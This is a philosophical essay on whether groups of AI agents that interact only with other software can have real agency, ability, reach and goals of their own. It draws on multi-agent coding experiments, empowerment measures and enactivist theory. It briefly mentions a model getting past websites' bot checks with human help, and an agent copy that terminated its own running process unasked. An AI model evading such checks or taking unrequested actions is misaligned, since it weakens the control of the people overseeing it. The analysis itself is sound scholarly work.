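# Could AI systems that interact only with other artificial systems gain a real capacity to act?

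## What the question asks

Since about 2023, software developers have been joining language models into groups. A language model is a neural network that continues text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. If several of them can exchange messages and run code, they can divide up a job, check one another's work and continue for days without anyone typing. Most such groups work for people and interact with them constantly. Some have no bodies and, while running, interact only with one another and with other software. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a group could have a capacity to act that matters, and about whether what it does would count as action at all.

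For example, ten language-model programs might share a message board and a code interpreter, which runs the code they write and returns the result. They have no other tools, such as internet access, a camera or a robot arm, and no person reads the board. What can the ten do together that one of them could not?

Ten programs can try ten approaches at once, or one can write a function while another writes tests that might break it. Their shared message board can hold far more text than a single model can take in at one time, so the group can keep track of a project too big for any member. But if the ten are copies of one model, a single copy with ten times the running time and a good set of notes could in principle play every role in turn and post messages to itself. A claim that the group can do something one member could not therefore needs to specify whether the member could not do it in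 the same time, with the same amount of computation, or at all.

Something close to this case has happened. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which sixteen copies of Claude, the company's model, wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor. The copies had no internet access. They shared a store of code, and each claimed a task by writing a small text file there, so that no two took the same one. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, the core of an operating system, for three families of processor (with some help from an existing compiler at one stage).

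That is impressive, but it doesn't show whether ten copies work better than one. Carlini's account includes no run of a single copy on the same budget, and some of the improvement must come from a newer model, since its predecessor could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not handle any big real project. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead copy of Claude that handed out searches to helpers beat a single copy by 90.2% on an in-house research test. But such systems also used nearly four times as many tokens (the word-pieces in which models read and write) as single agents did, and on a different test the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A good part of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from extra computation.

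### Ability, reach and ownership

"Potential for action" covers at least three things. Ability is what a system can get done when it tries a given kind of task. Reach is the part of the world its outputs can change. Ownership is whether it acts from its own goals or only carries out someone else's. Showing that a system has one of these is only weak evidence that it has the others.

Suppose the ten programs find a faster way to multiply matrices, but the machine wipes the board before anyone has looked. They had the ability but almost no effect outside the machine. Now suppose an engineer has mistakenly connected the interpreter to a shop's live price list, and the programs misread the data and set every price to zero. They have reach but very little ability. A person gave them the job in both cases, so their ownership is doubtful. For a possible case of ownership without ability or reach,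 suppose the ten have no task and start a chess league that nobody suggested, play badly, and leave no trace. Whether the league would really be theirs is the kind of question philosophers dispute, but even if it were, the programs would still lack ability and reach.

The compiler shows ability with reach but without much ownership. It has reach because Carlini published the code, so other people can run it. But he chose the goal, fixed some features of the design and spent most of his effort on the tests that the copies used to check their progress. He let the copies choose their next steps. No copy gave orders to the rest, and each mostly worked on whatever problem looked most obvious.

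Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe this difference as one between autonomy in means and autonomy in ends. They say a system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A system can meet all three conditions when somebody else has set the objective, and they state explicitly that the definition covers only means. In practice, most AI systems have autonomy only in means. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still supply most of the goals, while the system forms sub-goals and carries out plans. They add that the general idea of agency doesn't require this division, because humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans.

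Not every departure from instructions counts as a goal. One of the sixteen copies ended its own loop by shutting down the process that was running it. Nobody had asked it to, but this was surely an accident, as Carlini thought.

The distinction between ability and reach also has a precedent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate an AI system's "efficacy" by how much control it has within an environment and how much that environment matters to human life, combining the two into one score from 0 to 5. Near-total control of a simulated world gets a 3, and so does slight control of the physical world. This seems reasonable as a rough guide to risk, which is all they claim for it, but it doesn't suit this question because a group of brilliant programs confined to a simulation can get the same score as one clumsy robot.

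### From a language model to a group of agents

A language model by itself takes in some text, produces more, and stops. Developers keep it working by putting it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes either an answer or a request, for instance to run a piece of code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This goes on until the model outputs a message that it has finished or somebody stops it. Carlini's outer loop, which started a new session whenever the last one ended, was a few lines of script with no stopping condition.

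The other main part is memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a long job requires notes stored elsewhere. In the compiler project, each session began with no record of the previous one except what it could find in the shared files, where the model was instructed to keep progress notes. The "sixteen agents" were therefore sixteen loops that ran nearly 2,000 short sessions in total. Only the files lasted from one day to the next, which makes it hard to identify the individuals that did the work.

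The industry calls a model in such a loop an AI agent, though descriptions vary a little. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop that observes, plans, calls tools, updates memory and verifies outcomes. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical textbook, lists the model, the tools, the memory and the cycle of decisions that connects them. The textbook also warns that an agent with a complicated task may refine its plan over and over.

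A multi-agent system is several of these working together. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses one formal scheme for both cases. It numbers the agents from 1 to N, so N = 1 describes a lone agent and a larger N describes a group. At each time step the environment moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance and partly on what the agents do. Each agent acts on a history that may include tool results, the contents of a shared workspace and other agents' contributions. Sending a message counts as an action. For each of the ten programs, the other nine are therefore part of its surroundings, and they can respond to what it does.

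Groups of agents differ in who directs whom. A supervisor can divide the task among specialists, as in Anthropic's research system. The agents can also work as equals, as they did on the compiler, or argue opposite sides to find the better-supported answer.

None of this shows that an AI agent has agency in the philosopher's sense, which is the capacity to act rather than merely have things happen in or through one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects to such broad use of the term and proposes grading systems on several scales instead, including autonomy and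 the complexity of their goals. It allows for environments that are neither physical nor digital, such as a space of mathematical theorems, so on that approach the ten programs at least have an environment to act in.

### Bodies and meanings

The ten programs have no bodies, but their messages could still be about something, because grounding is different from embodiment. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Every program runs on some machine, but they regard its behaviour as independent of which machine. Grounding is the link between a symbol and what it stands for. In their account, the link has to be consistent and causal, and lead to something outside the symbols. A dictionary lacks grounding for a reader who knows none of the words, since each entry leads only to more entries.

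A code interpreter can supply some grounding without a body. If one of the ten posts that a function sorts a list correctly, another can run the function and find out. The word "sorts" is then tied to something that doesn't depend on what the group writes. The interpreter does much less to ground "cold" or "hungry". Chai and Railton describe an in-between case, smart glasses that instruct their wearer. The system sees through a camera and adjusts its advice to what the wearer does, so it gets its grounding through the wearer's body. Other authors count a body in a physics simulation as virtual embodiment.

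Ma and Narayanan think that anything with a body is grounded, but that a system can be grounded without a body. Their example is a language model that roams the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn money, with a cooperative human who transfers funds and gets it past the checks websites use to keep bots out. Because a human helps it, the model is a poor example of an AI system that interacts only with other artificial systems. Their thesis is also about intelligence, which leaves open whether this sort of grounding is enough for agency.

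### How closed is a closed group?

"Only with other artificial systems" can describe very different arrangements. One extreme is a sealed simulation, in which programs exchange messages inside an invented world that an operator can reset. Even there, code tools make a difference, because whether code runs doesn't depend on what the group has agreed. The other extreme is a group on a network that carries real software, money or readers, such as Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026. Noema's *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* (2026) reports that Moltbook's rules let only AI agents post, while humans may watch. A post can therefore change what a human reader believes or does.

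In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat closure as a matter of degree. They discuss markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and they use "permeability" for the extent to which events inside and outside such a market influence each other. They doubt that anyone would want a fully closed market, since "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". That is true of a market that exists to serve people, but it leaves open whether a closed group could have abilities of no use to anyone. They also point out that no single party controls how permeable such an economy is, so a group that one developer has closed may not stay closed when others connect to it.

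Networks that carry money fit badly into the usual categories of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated ones, mediated ones (where a system affects the world only through people), and physical ones (where it handles tangible objects). A program that makes a payment by itself has a real effect without acting through a person or handling anything tangible.

A group can also be closed while it runs but open before and after. The compiler reached the outside world afterwards, through publication, and human influence came in beforehand, through training. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the copies had no internet access, but the model had already learned from an enormous body of human writing. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, saying that the compiler looks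 like "a competent textbook implementation", and people wrote the textbooks. Even a sealed group of language models works with human concepts and examples, so anyone who credits it with aims of its own has to show that those aims didn't also come from human writing. Not every artificial system depends on human examples in this way. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and did better as its makers removed human input, although people had still invented the games.

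Humans can also influence the group during the run. When the sixteen copies reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by rewriting the tests so that GCC, an established compiler that people had developed over decades, handled most of the files and each copy had different bugs to work on. He changed the copies' environment without sending them any messages, but on a strict reading this still means the group was not closed.

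### Four views and three disputes

There are four main views of what acting requires. The most permissive counts any system with a working feedback loop as an agent. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) gives a well-known version, which requires the system to interact with its environment, run without direct outside control and learn from experience. A stricter view counts only systems that keep themselves in existence as living things do. Wissuchek and Zschech list the conditions of one such account as individuality, the power to initiate exchanges with the environment, and norms that guide behaviour. A third view is that a group can itself be an agent if its joint behaviour makes best sense as the pursuit of one goal. On the fourth view, a system becomes an agent when others demand reasons from it and hold it to account.

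When applied to a case like the ten programs, these views differ on whether interaction adds abilities that no member has alone, whether it produces goals and norms that nobody supplied, and whether events in the group have effects outside it.

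## The view that a working feedback loop is enough

On the most permissive view, a system acts if it changes its surroundings, registers the result and adjusts what it does next. It doesn't need a body, a brain or contact with people. Philosophers call such accounts functionalist because they define agency by how a system works, whatever it is made of. If one of these accounts is correct, ten programs that exchange messages and run code are already agents of some kind, and the interesting question is how much agency they have.

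The best case for this view starts with very simple creatures. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and turns itself on when dust builds up. A grain of sand might follow a similar path in a current, but it doesn't use information about its surroundings to achieve anything. Agents must also have evolved from parts that were not agents, which is easier to understand if even a little agency helped the earliest organisms to survive.

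The surroundings don't have to be physical either. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, find no difference in principle between choosing a movement in physical space and choosing an action in a more abstract space, such as language. A robot can produce new data by moving, so it may learn about cause and effect faster, but a program with enough of the right observations could learn the same things without moving. (They also think a real body has to maintain itself, so they are not functionalists of this sort, but their point about action doesn't depend on that.) If they are right about action, the ten programs can serve as one another's surroundings, and each has a feedback loop that runs through the other nine.

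In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung also argues that agency doesn't require a biological brain. If it did, an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human would still not be an agent, which he finds implausible. He keeps agency separate from consciousness because consciousness is so hard to investigate that tying the two together would make every claim about agency equally hard to settle. But Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, since otherwise his account couldn't describe how AI systems differ from one another. That assumption is reasonable in a tool for comparing systems, though it means the account isn't independent evidence that machines can act.

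A looser argument for the same view is based on consequences. In Noema, Ben Bariach cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who compared looking for a mind behind behaviour to watching a cricket match and looking for the team spirit as well as the players. Bariach concludes that a system which reliably pursues goals and acquires resources is a serious challenge whether or not it has an inner life. That is true, but it doesn't show that the system acts, since floods also have serious consequences and they don't act.

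### Three criteria and seven capacities

Floridi and Sanders (2004) give an influential version of the view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Their three criteria for agency are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if it can change its "transition rules", which determine what state comes next. Floridi and Sanders wanted a concept of agent that would cover software, animals and organisations, so that people could discuss the good and harm these do without first deciding whether they have minds or free will.

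The ten programs seem to meet all three criteria. They respond to messages, a script can restart them when no message has arrived, and they can change how they work by leaving notes for themselves. But plenty of ordinary office software could also meet the criteria, which don't distinguish a system that barely passes from one that passes easily.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. The first six are representing its environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it; having goals and putting resources into them; estimating the value of each available behaviour; choosing between behaviours on that basis; planning a sequence of actions and tracking its progress; and learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened. The seventh, autonomy, is the ability to do all this more or less without outside control. Agents therefore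 differ along seven dimensions and cannot be ranked by a single number.

Other programs can most obviously help a program learn. If a program predicts that its partner will accept a piece of code, but the partner finds a bug in it, the program has received the sort of feedback that Chai and Railton have in mind. None of the seven capacities on their list concerns where a system's effects occur or how large they are, so a group loses none of them by being isolated. They also treat "digital agents", which perceive and act entirely within digital environments, as one of the three main kinds of AI agent.

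### A profile of the ten programs

Dung's list is shorter and stricter. Its five dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, and one of them does count against a closed group. Suppose an engineer gives the ten programs a library of code to maintain and then leaves. The programs have their message board and interpreter but no connection to anything else.

A system is goal-directed in Dung's minimal sense if it seeks some state in many different situations and restores it after a disturbance, so that crediting it with a goal helps to predict what it will do. A chess program passes this test, but a pocket calculator doesn't. The ten programs should pass easily, since we can predict that they will repair a function after a bad edit breaks it. A higher level requires the system to represent how valuable an outcome is separately from which actions lead to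 it, and to choose by combining the two. Psychologists test animals for this by training them to work for a food, making the food unattractive, and seeing whether they keep working. The engineer could run a similar test by posting a note that nobody needs one part of the library any more. If the programs stop working on that part at once, that is some evidence of the higher level, but if they continue, they are probably acting from habit.

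Dung holds that autonomy begins with the ability to start one's own behaviour. He argues that ChatGPT lacks this ability because it does nothing until somebody sends a prompt, while video-game systems that keep going without one have it. Each program in the group also waits for a prompt, but the other programs supply the prompts, so the group keeps going. Interaction makes a real difference here, though a single program would gain just as much from a loop that fed it its own notes. At the higher level, which cats reach, a system relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and can acquire goals that its designer didn't intend. The ten programs can record what they learn, but the set-up doesn't guarantee that they will acquire new goals.

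Dung thinks that an observer can usually tell how autonomous a system is from its behaviour. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, suggests that this can be difficult. Noema reports that a security researcher found no mechanism there for checking whether an "agent" was a person with a script, and that a *Wired* journalist joined and posted as an agent.

The closed group does worst on efficacy, which is the ability to affect the world without help. Dung gives a plain language model no efficacy at all, because it only produces text for a person to act on. A game-playing system has low efficacy because its world is virtual. To score high, a system must act directly and successfully on the physical world with no human assisting or monitoring it. The ten programs can rewrite files and run code, so they score low, and more skill could not raise their score while they remain closed. Dung accepts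 that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has diminished agency because they lack efficacy, even though they score high on the other four dimensions. That may be the closest human parallel to a very capable closed group. Oddly, part of a system's agency depends on what it is connected to. If the engineer connected the interpreter to a factory, the programs would gain efficacy without changing in any other way.

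To plan, the system must have learned that some things are worth doing because of what they make possible later. A program that writes tests before it writes the code has learned this to some degree. Dung notes that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge between conversations is severely limited in how far ahead it can plan. The shared board partly removes that limit, since a plan one program posts on Monday can still guide the others on Friday.

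Intentionality, the most demanding of the five, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung suggests two conditions that would together be enough. The system must have beliefs, which are roughly states that carry information, can combine with different motives and change in response to evidence. It must also be able to consider its reasons as reasons, and to endorse or reject them. Many exchanges on the message board would appear to meet these conditions. For example, one program explains why it chose a method, another objects, and the first withdraws it. But a model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its choice. And if one program acts while another criticises, it isn't clear that either meets both conditions. Dung recommends examining a system's internal representations as well as its verbal reasoning. Until someone does that for the ten programs, their score on this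 dimension is unknown.

Dung allows us to say that one system has more agency than another only when it scores at least as high on every dimension of the profile and higher on at least one. The ten programs and the robot vacuum therefore can't be ranked, because the programs plan much better but the vacuum cleans a real floor. The group seems to have more agency than a single chatbot, since it keeps itself going, changes files and plans further ahead. Most of that advantage might disappear if the group were compared with a single program that had the same loop, tools and notes.

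### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan offer the most direct reply to the possible objection that a loop through other software never touches anything real. Their January 2026 paper separates grounding from embodiment. They define intelligence by four properties (motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience) and ask whether any of these requires a body.

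Motivation requires some states to be better than others. A system that has learned only which symbols tend to follow which has no such ordering, so the ordering has to come from grounding, meaning links between the symbols and something outside them. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. To understand cause and effect, a system has to change something and see what follows, in an environment with consistent rules. To learn from experience, it has to tell good states from bad ones and move towards the good ones, as programs have done in chess and Go. Three of the four properties therefore need grounding, but none of the four needs a location in physical space.

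Some theorists tie motivation to a living body's need to keep itself within safe limits. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one difficult, long-running goal in a complicated environment, and that a rich enough digital environment could provide other goals that are just as difficult. They admit that such an environment would be hard to build, but regard this as a practical problem.

This is a good argument against the view that intelligence obviously needs a body, but it offers less support for the idea that the ten programs are agents. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as anything, with or without a body, that senses and interacts continuously with an environment through a loop of perception and action, so agency without a body is one of their premises. They also say that an algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, so even if they are right, the programs could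 have ability without ownership.

Closed groups in particular face a further difficulty. Ma and Narayanan say that the reward a system learns from must be grounded in "real-world utility". Running code gives the ten programs some grounding, but whether the code is useful depends on whether somebody wants it.

### Control, measured in bits

The profiles so far depend on judgement. There is also a numerical measure of how much control a feedback loop gives a system, which dates from 2005. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treat the path from a system's actions to its sensors as a communication channel and ask how much information could get through. Let A be the action and S′ what the system senses afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits that S′ reveals about A:

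I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

The sum runs over all actions and all results. Its value depends on how often the system picks each action, so Klyubin and colleagues use the largest value that any pattern of choices could give:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all distributions p(a)

In the basic definition of empowerment, only effects that the system can sense count, so a system with no control over what it senses has zero empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, this control doesn't add to your empowerment. But their definition also allows the measured outcome, S′, to be any function of the variables downstream of the action, so it can be used to measure a system's empowerment over a particular thing, such as a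 lock.

Suppose a program can send any of four messages to a partner. If the partner never replies, the program receives the same input whatever it sends, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If the partner answers each message differently, the reply identifies which message was sent, and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which the program reaches by using all four messages equally often. If the partner has only two answers, one for the first two messages and one for the others, empowerment is 1 bit when it makes no errors. If it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the errors add 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which reduces empowerment to 0.53 bits.

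A thermostat elsewhere in the building has no connection to either program. Its reading has the same probabilities whatever the program sends, so the program's empowerment over it is 0 bits in all three cases. Ten exchanges with the partner that answers each message differently would give the program 20 bits if it remembered all the replies, but its empowerment over the thermostat would still be 0 bits.

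The 2 bits don't show that the program has a partner or can accomplish anything. It would also get 2 bits if it wrote one of its four messages to a file and read the file back. Klyubin and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent in permanent darkness can produce a flash that it can see. The flash counts towards the agent's empowerment even if it is useless. Ten programs could therefore score very well by exchanging messages all day, even if they accomplished nothing.

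A partner matters more when it controls something the program doesn't. Suppose a lock opens only if two keys turn at once, and the program and its partner each hold one key. If the partner never turns its key, nothing the program does affects the lock, so the program's empowerment over the lock is 0 bits.

If the partner turns its key at random half the time, the program can always keep the lock shut but can open it on only half its attempts. Its empowerment is highest when it turns its key 40% of the time, so that the lock opens 20% of the time. An event with a 20% chance has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The partner's randomness accounts for 0.40 bits, since it matters only when the program turns its key, and the remaining 0.32 bits are the program's empowerment. If the program could see in advance when the partner was going to turn its key, it would have 1 bit on those occasions and none on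 the others, an average of 0.5 bits. If the partner turns its key whenever the program signals, the program decides whether the lock opens and has the full 1 bit.

So a program can go from having no control over something to having complete control because another program responds to it, and neither needs a body or a person. This is probably the clearest result for the functionalist view. The gain in control comes from how the other program behaves, since the keys and the lock are the same in all three cases.

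But empowerment measures a program's options and doesn't measure whether the program has goals. The maximum covers every pattern of choices the program could make, including ones it never will. A program that sends messages at random therefore has the same empowerment as one carrying out a careful plan, provided the partner responds to both in the same way. Dung considers a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It might affect the world without help, but he doesn't count it as an agent, because it has no goal.

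Klyubin and colleagues propose empowerment as something for a system to maximise. A system that did this would look for situations that gave it more control, whatever its task. Its goal would be very general, but would still come from whoever programmed it.

The measure is also hard to apply to language models. An action may be a whole page of text, and the formula requires the probability of each result after every page the model could have written. In practice, a researcher would have to group the possible pages into a manageable number of types, and the estimate would depend on how they were grouped.

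### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca thinks that Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency are far too broad. His counterexample in *From AI to Octopi and Back* is the arm of an octopus. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, the nerves in the arm determine where it bends, without the brain's involvement, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The arm is interactive because it responds to what it touches, autonomous because it moves without instructions from the brain, and adaptive because it uses patterns of movement that it has probably learned from experience, but it would be strange to call it an agent.

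Figà-Talamanca gives two reasons why it would be strange, and the first is about interpretation. Suppose a severed tentacle picks up a piece of food and bends exactly as it would have done on the living animal. On the animal, this movement was fetching because it took the food to the mouth, but without the animal it could just as well be inspection or a purposeless twitch. We can say what the tentacle is doing only by referring to the whole octopus. Figà-Talamanca thinks the same is true of AI systems. Software that picks a car's route is "driving" only because a person has decided to go somewhere.

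The second part is about goals. He argues that an agent has "functional unity", meaning that it both generates its goals and pursues them. Only the whole octopus qualifies as an agent, because the tentacle pursues goals without generating them, and the brain arguably generates them but doesn't pursue them by itself.

One might object that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can describe what each sailor does as intentional even when taken on its own, which we can't do with the ship's compass.

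He seems not to realise how much this reply helps the functionalist. Someone who came across the ten programs, with no idea who had started them or why, could still see that they were trying to keep the tests passing, and could predict what they would do after the next bad edit. In this respect they are more like the sailors than the compass. His examples of AI, route planners and recommendation systems, do one narrow job for a user who is present. The argument from interpretation is much weaker against systems that work for days on their own.

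A functionalist can also accept that the tentacle is an agent to a very small degree. If sponge larvae and vacuum cleaners have some claim to agency, it isn't outrageous to give the tentacle one too. That doesn't require treating it as the octopus's equal, because the octopus can plan and the tentacle, as far as anyone knows, cannot. The counterexample is therefore a serious problem for three pass-or-fail criteria, but much less of one for a profile.

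Figà-Talamanca replies that a concept loses its meaning if stretched far enough. He thinks that if AI systems are agents only in a special sense, they should have a different name, and he suggests "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of the environment that an agent uses and modifies for its own purposes. AI systems are contested scaffolds because it can be hard to say whose action their output is. van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also wants a narrower concept, and would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Dung would reply that a concept that excludes every AI system doesn't help researchers who need to compare them.

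That dispute is partly about words, unlike the argument about goals. The engineer gave the ten programs the task of maintaining their library, and even a very good profile doesn't change that. "Scaffold" describes them fairly well while they do what the engineer asked. If they began to pursue something nobody asked for, the word would fit badly, and Figà-Talamanca's own test would favour calling them agents.

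### Agency from one point of view

The remaining worry is that whether something counts as an agent may depend on how one looks at it. Floridi and Sanders say that it does. They hold that a system is or isn't an agent at a "level of abstraction", meaning a set of features that someone has chosen to observe.

For example, suppose one of the ten programs keeps a private file of notes. On Monday another program asks it to sort a list, and it uses a slow method. It then writes down a faster method, which it uses when the same request comes on Tuesday. An observer who sees only the messages will conclude that the program has changed its transition rules, and so is adaptable, because the same request now leads to a different response. An observer who can also read the file will see a fixed neural network applying the same rules to a different input, and will conclude that the program is not adaptable.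 Both are correct, because whether the program is adaptable depends on what the observer can see.

This makes the octopus argument a little harder to assess. Figà-Talamanca takes the three criteria to be internal properties that make a system an agent whether or not anyone interprets it as one. But if the criteria apply only at a level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders could say that the tentacle is an agent when a biologist studies it separately and only a part when a biologist studies the whole animal, though many people will find that reply too easy.

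The functionalist can reply that dependence on a frame is different from dependence on opinion. Once the observer has chosen which features to include, whether the system meets the criteria is a matter of fact. Dung says something similar about goals. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in crediting a system with goals when this helps to predict or explain its behaviour, but he insists that the pattern the interpreter finds in the behaviour is objective and doesn't exist only relative to the interpreter.

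That seems right, but it means that whether the ten programs are agents has no answer until someone specifies what to observe and where the system ends. People may have reasons to prefer one specification to another. For example, a company that wants to avoid blame for its software could choose a specification under which the software appears to act alone.

Empowerment over the lock depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A single program's empowerment is 0, 0.32 or 1 bit, depending on what its partner does. If both programs, with both keys, are treated as one system, its empowerment is 1 bit in every case, because some of its possible actions open the lock and others keep it shut. The program therefore gained control through interaction, although the pair had it all along, and neither description is enough to tell who wanted the lock open.

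## The view that only self-maintaining systems act

A functionalist can't say whether the ten programs are agents until someone decides what to observe and where the system ends. Enactivism, a tradition in philosophy and cognitive science, explains minds by how living things maintain themselves. Enactivists think a real agent settles both questions for itself. An organism draws its own boundary by constantly making and repairing its parts, and it has something to act for because it will fall apart if it stops. Software normally has neither feature. If enactivists are right, the ten programs could be extremely capable and still never act.

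Many later writers on AI start from the version of this view in *Defining Agency* (2009). In that paper, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin with the idea that older definitions roughly share, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. Because most of those definitions rely on words like "sense", "act" and "goal", which are as unclear as "agent", the three writers ask what must be true of a system before such words apply to it. They arrive at three conditions.

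### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer are a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think most robots are individuals only in a similar sense. Their parts hold together mechanically, and a designer judges the whole by how well it performs. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. Some agents must therefore distinguish themselves, and organisms do so by continually rebuilding themselves.

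Interactional asymmetry means that the system, rather than its surroundings, is the source of what it does. It can't be a matter of who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do the work and is still flying somewhere. Nor can it be a matter of who causes most of the movement. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent only has to change, some of the time, the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

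dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), over an interval T, for some conditions p in Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third lets the system, but not the environment, change some of those conditions. For example, the diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as just another variable, so their account still depends partly on the observer.

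Normativity means that the system acts according to a norm of its own. An agent can fail at what it is doing, unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The system needn't be conscious of the norm, but the norm has to come from how the system is organised, so that some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because the temperature it maintains matters only to the people in the room.

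Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the norm come from it? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
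| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts apply to particular interactions. Warmth is good for the kitten, but its mother provides it. If the kitten crawled over to her, it would presumably count as acting.

### The bacterium and the sugar

Some bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. A bacterium is an individual because its metabolism produces the molecules that carry out its chemical reactions and the membrane that keeps them together. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays and the bacterium soon ceases to exist.

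Self-maintenance also gives the bacterium norms. Sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar, and a poison is bad because it damages the membrane or the reactions. These values follow from what the bacterium needs to survive, so nobody has to assign them.

The asymmetry comes from how the bacterium swims. It rotates thread-like flagella and changes how often they reverse direction according to whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. If a current carried it to the same place, the bacterium would not have acted.

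Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an observer can see the bacterium moving through space, but the bacterium itself has only one quantity to go on, which rises and falls as its flagella turn. It has no idea where it is. The ten programs also have no sense of location and receive strings of symbols, but that doesn't rule them out as agents. On this account, they lack a connection between what they do and whether they continue to exist.

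### Operations and actions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. A model fails the individuality condition because people produce and maintain it, and running it doesn't change it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the fixed network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program is running.

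The model doesn't meet the normativity condition because engineers chose the measure of error that shaped it, and because nothing happens to it when it makes a mistake. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often detect its own mistakes when asked to, but otherwise doesn't. This evidence has weakened because, as they acknowledge, developers now often build self-checking into the model.

The result is less clear for asymmetry. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but developers have extended such models with memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some of his agency through notes and photographs. An extended model can be less purely reactive, because its own output changes what it will react to next. But Barandiaran and Almendros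 don't think any of these extensions, including interaction with other models, supplies individuality or norms.

On this view, a model performs operations, not actions. An operation is a series of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end, while an action gets its purpose from the agent that performs it. "Task" is the neutral word for what the two have in common. A program and a librarian can both do the task of sorting a list of books, but only the librarian acts, because she cares about getting it right and will be dissatisfied if she doesn't. The program just carries out steps that are useful to other people.

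Putting ten programs together therefore helps least with the conditions they are furthest from meeting. Their messages change the circumstances under which they respond to one another, which fits the third equation quite well. But that equation concerns asymmetry, the condition that a single program with notes and tools could already partly meet.

### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches the harsher conclusion that the term "AI agent" should be dropped, because he thinks an algorithm always works on behalf of whoever supplied its goals. Like Barandiaran, he bases agency on the way organisms make themselves, but he also argues from the kind of world that algorithms operate in.

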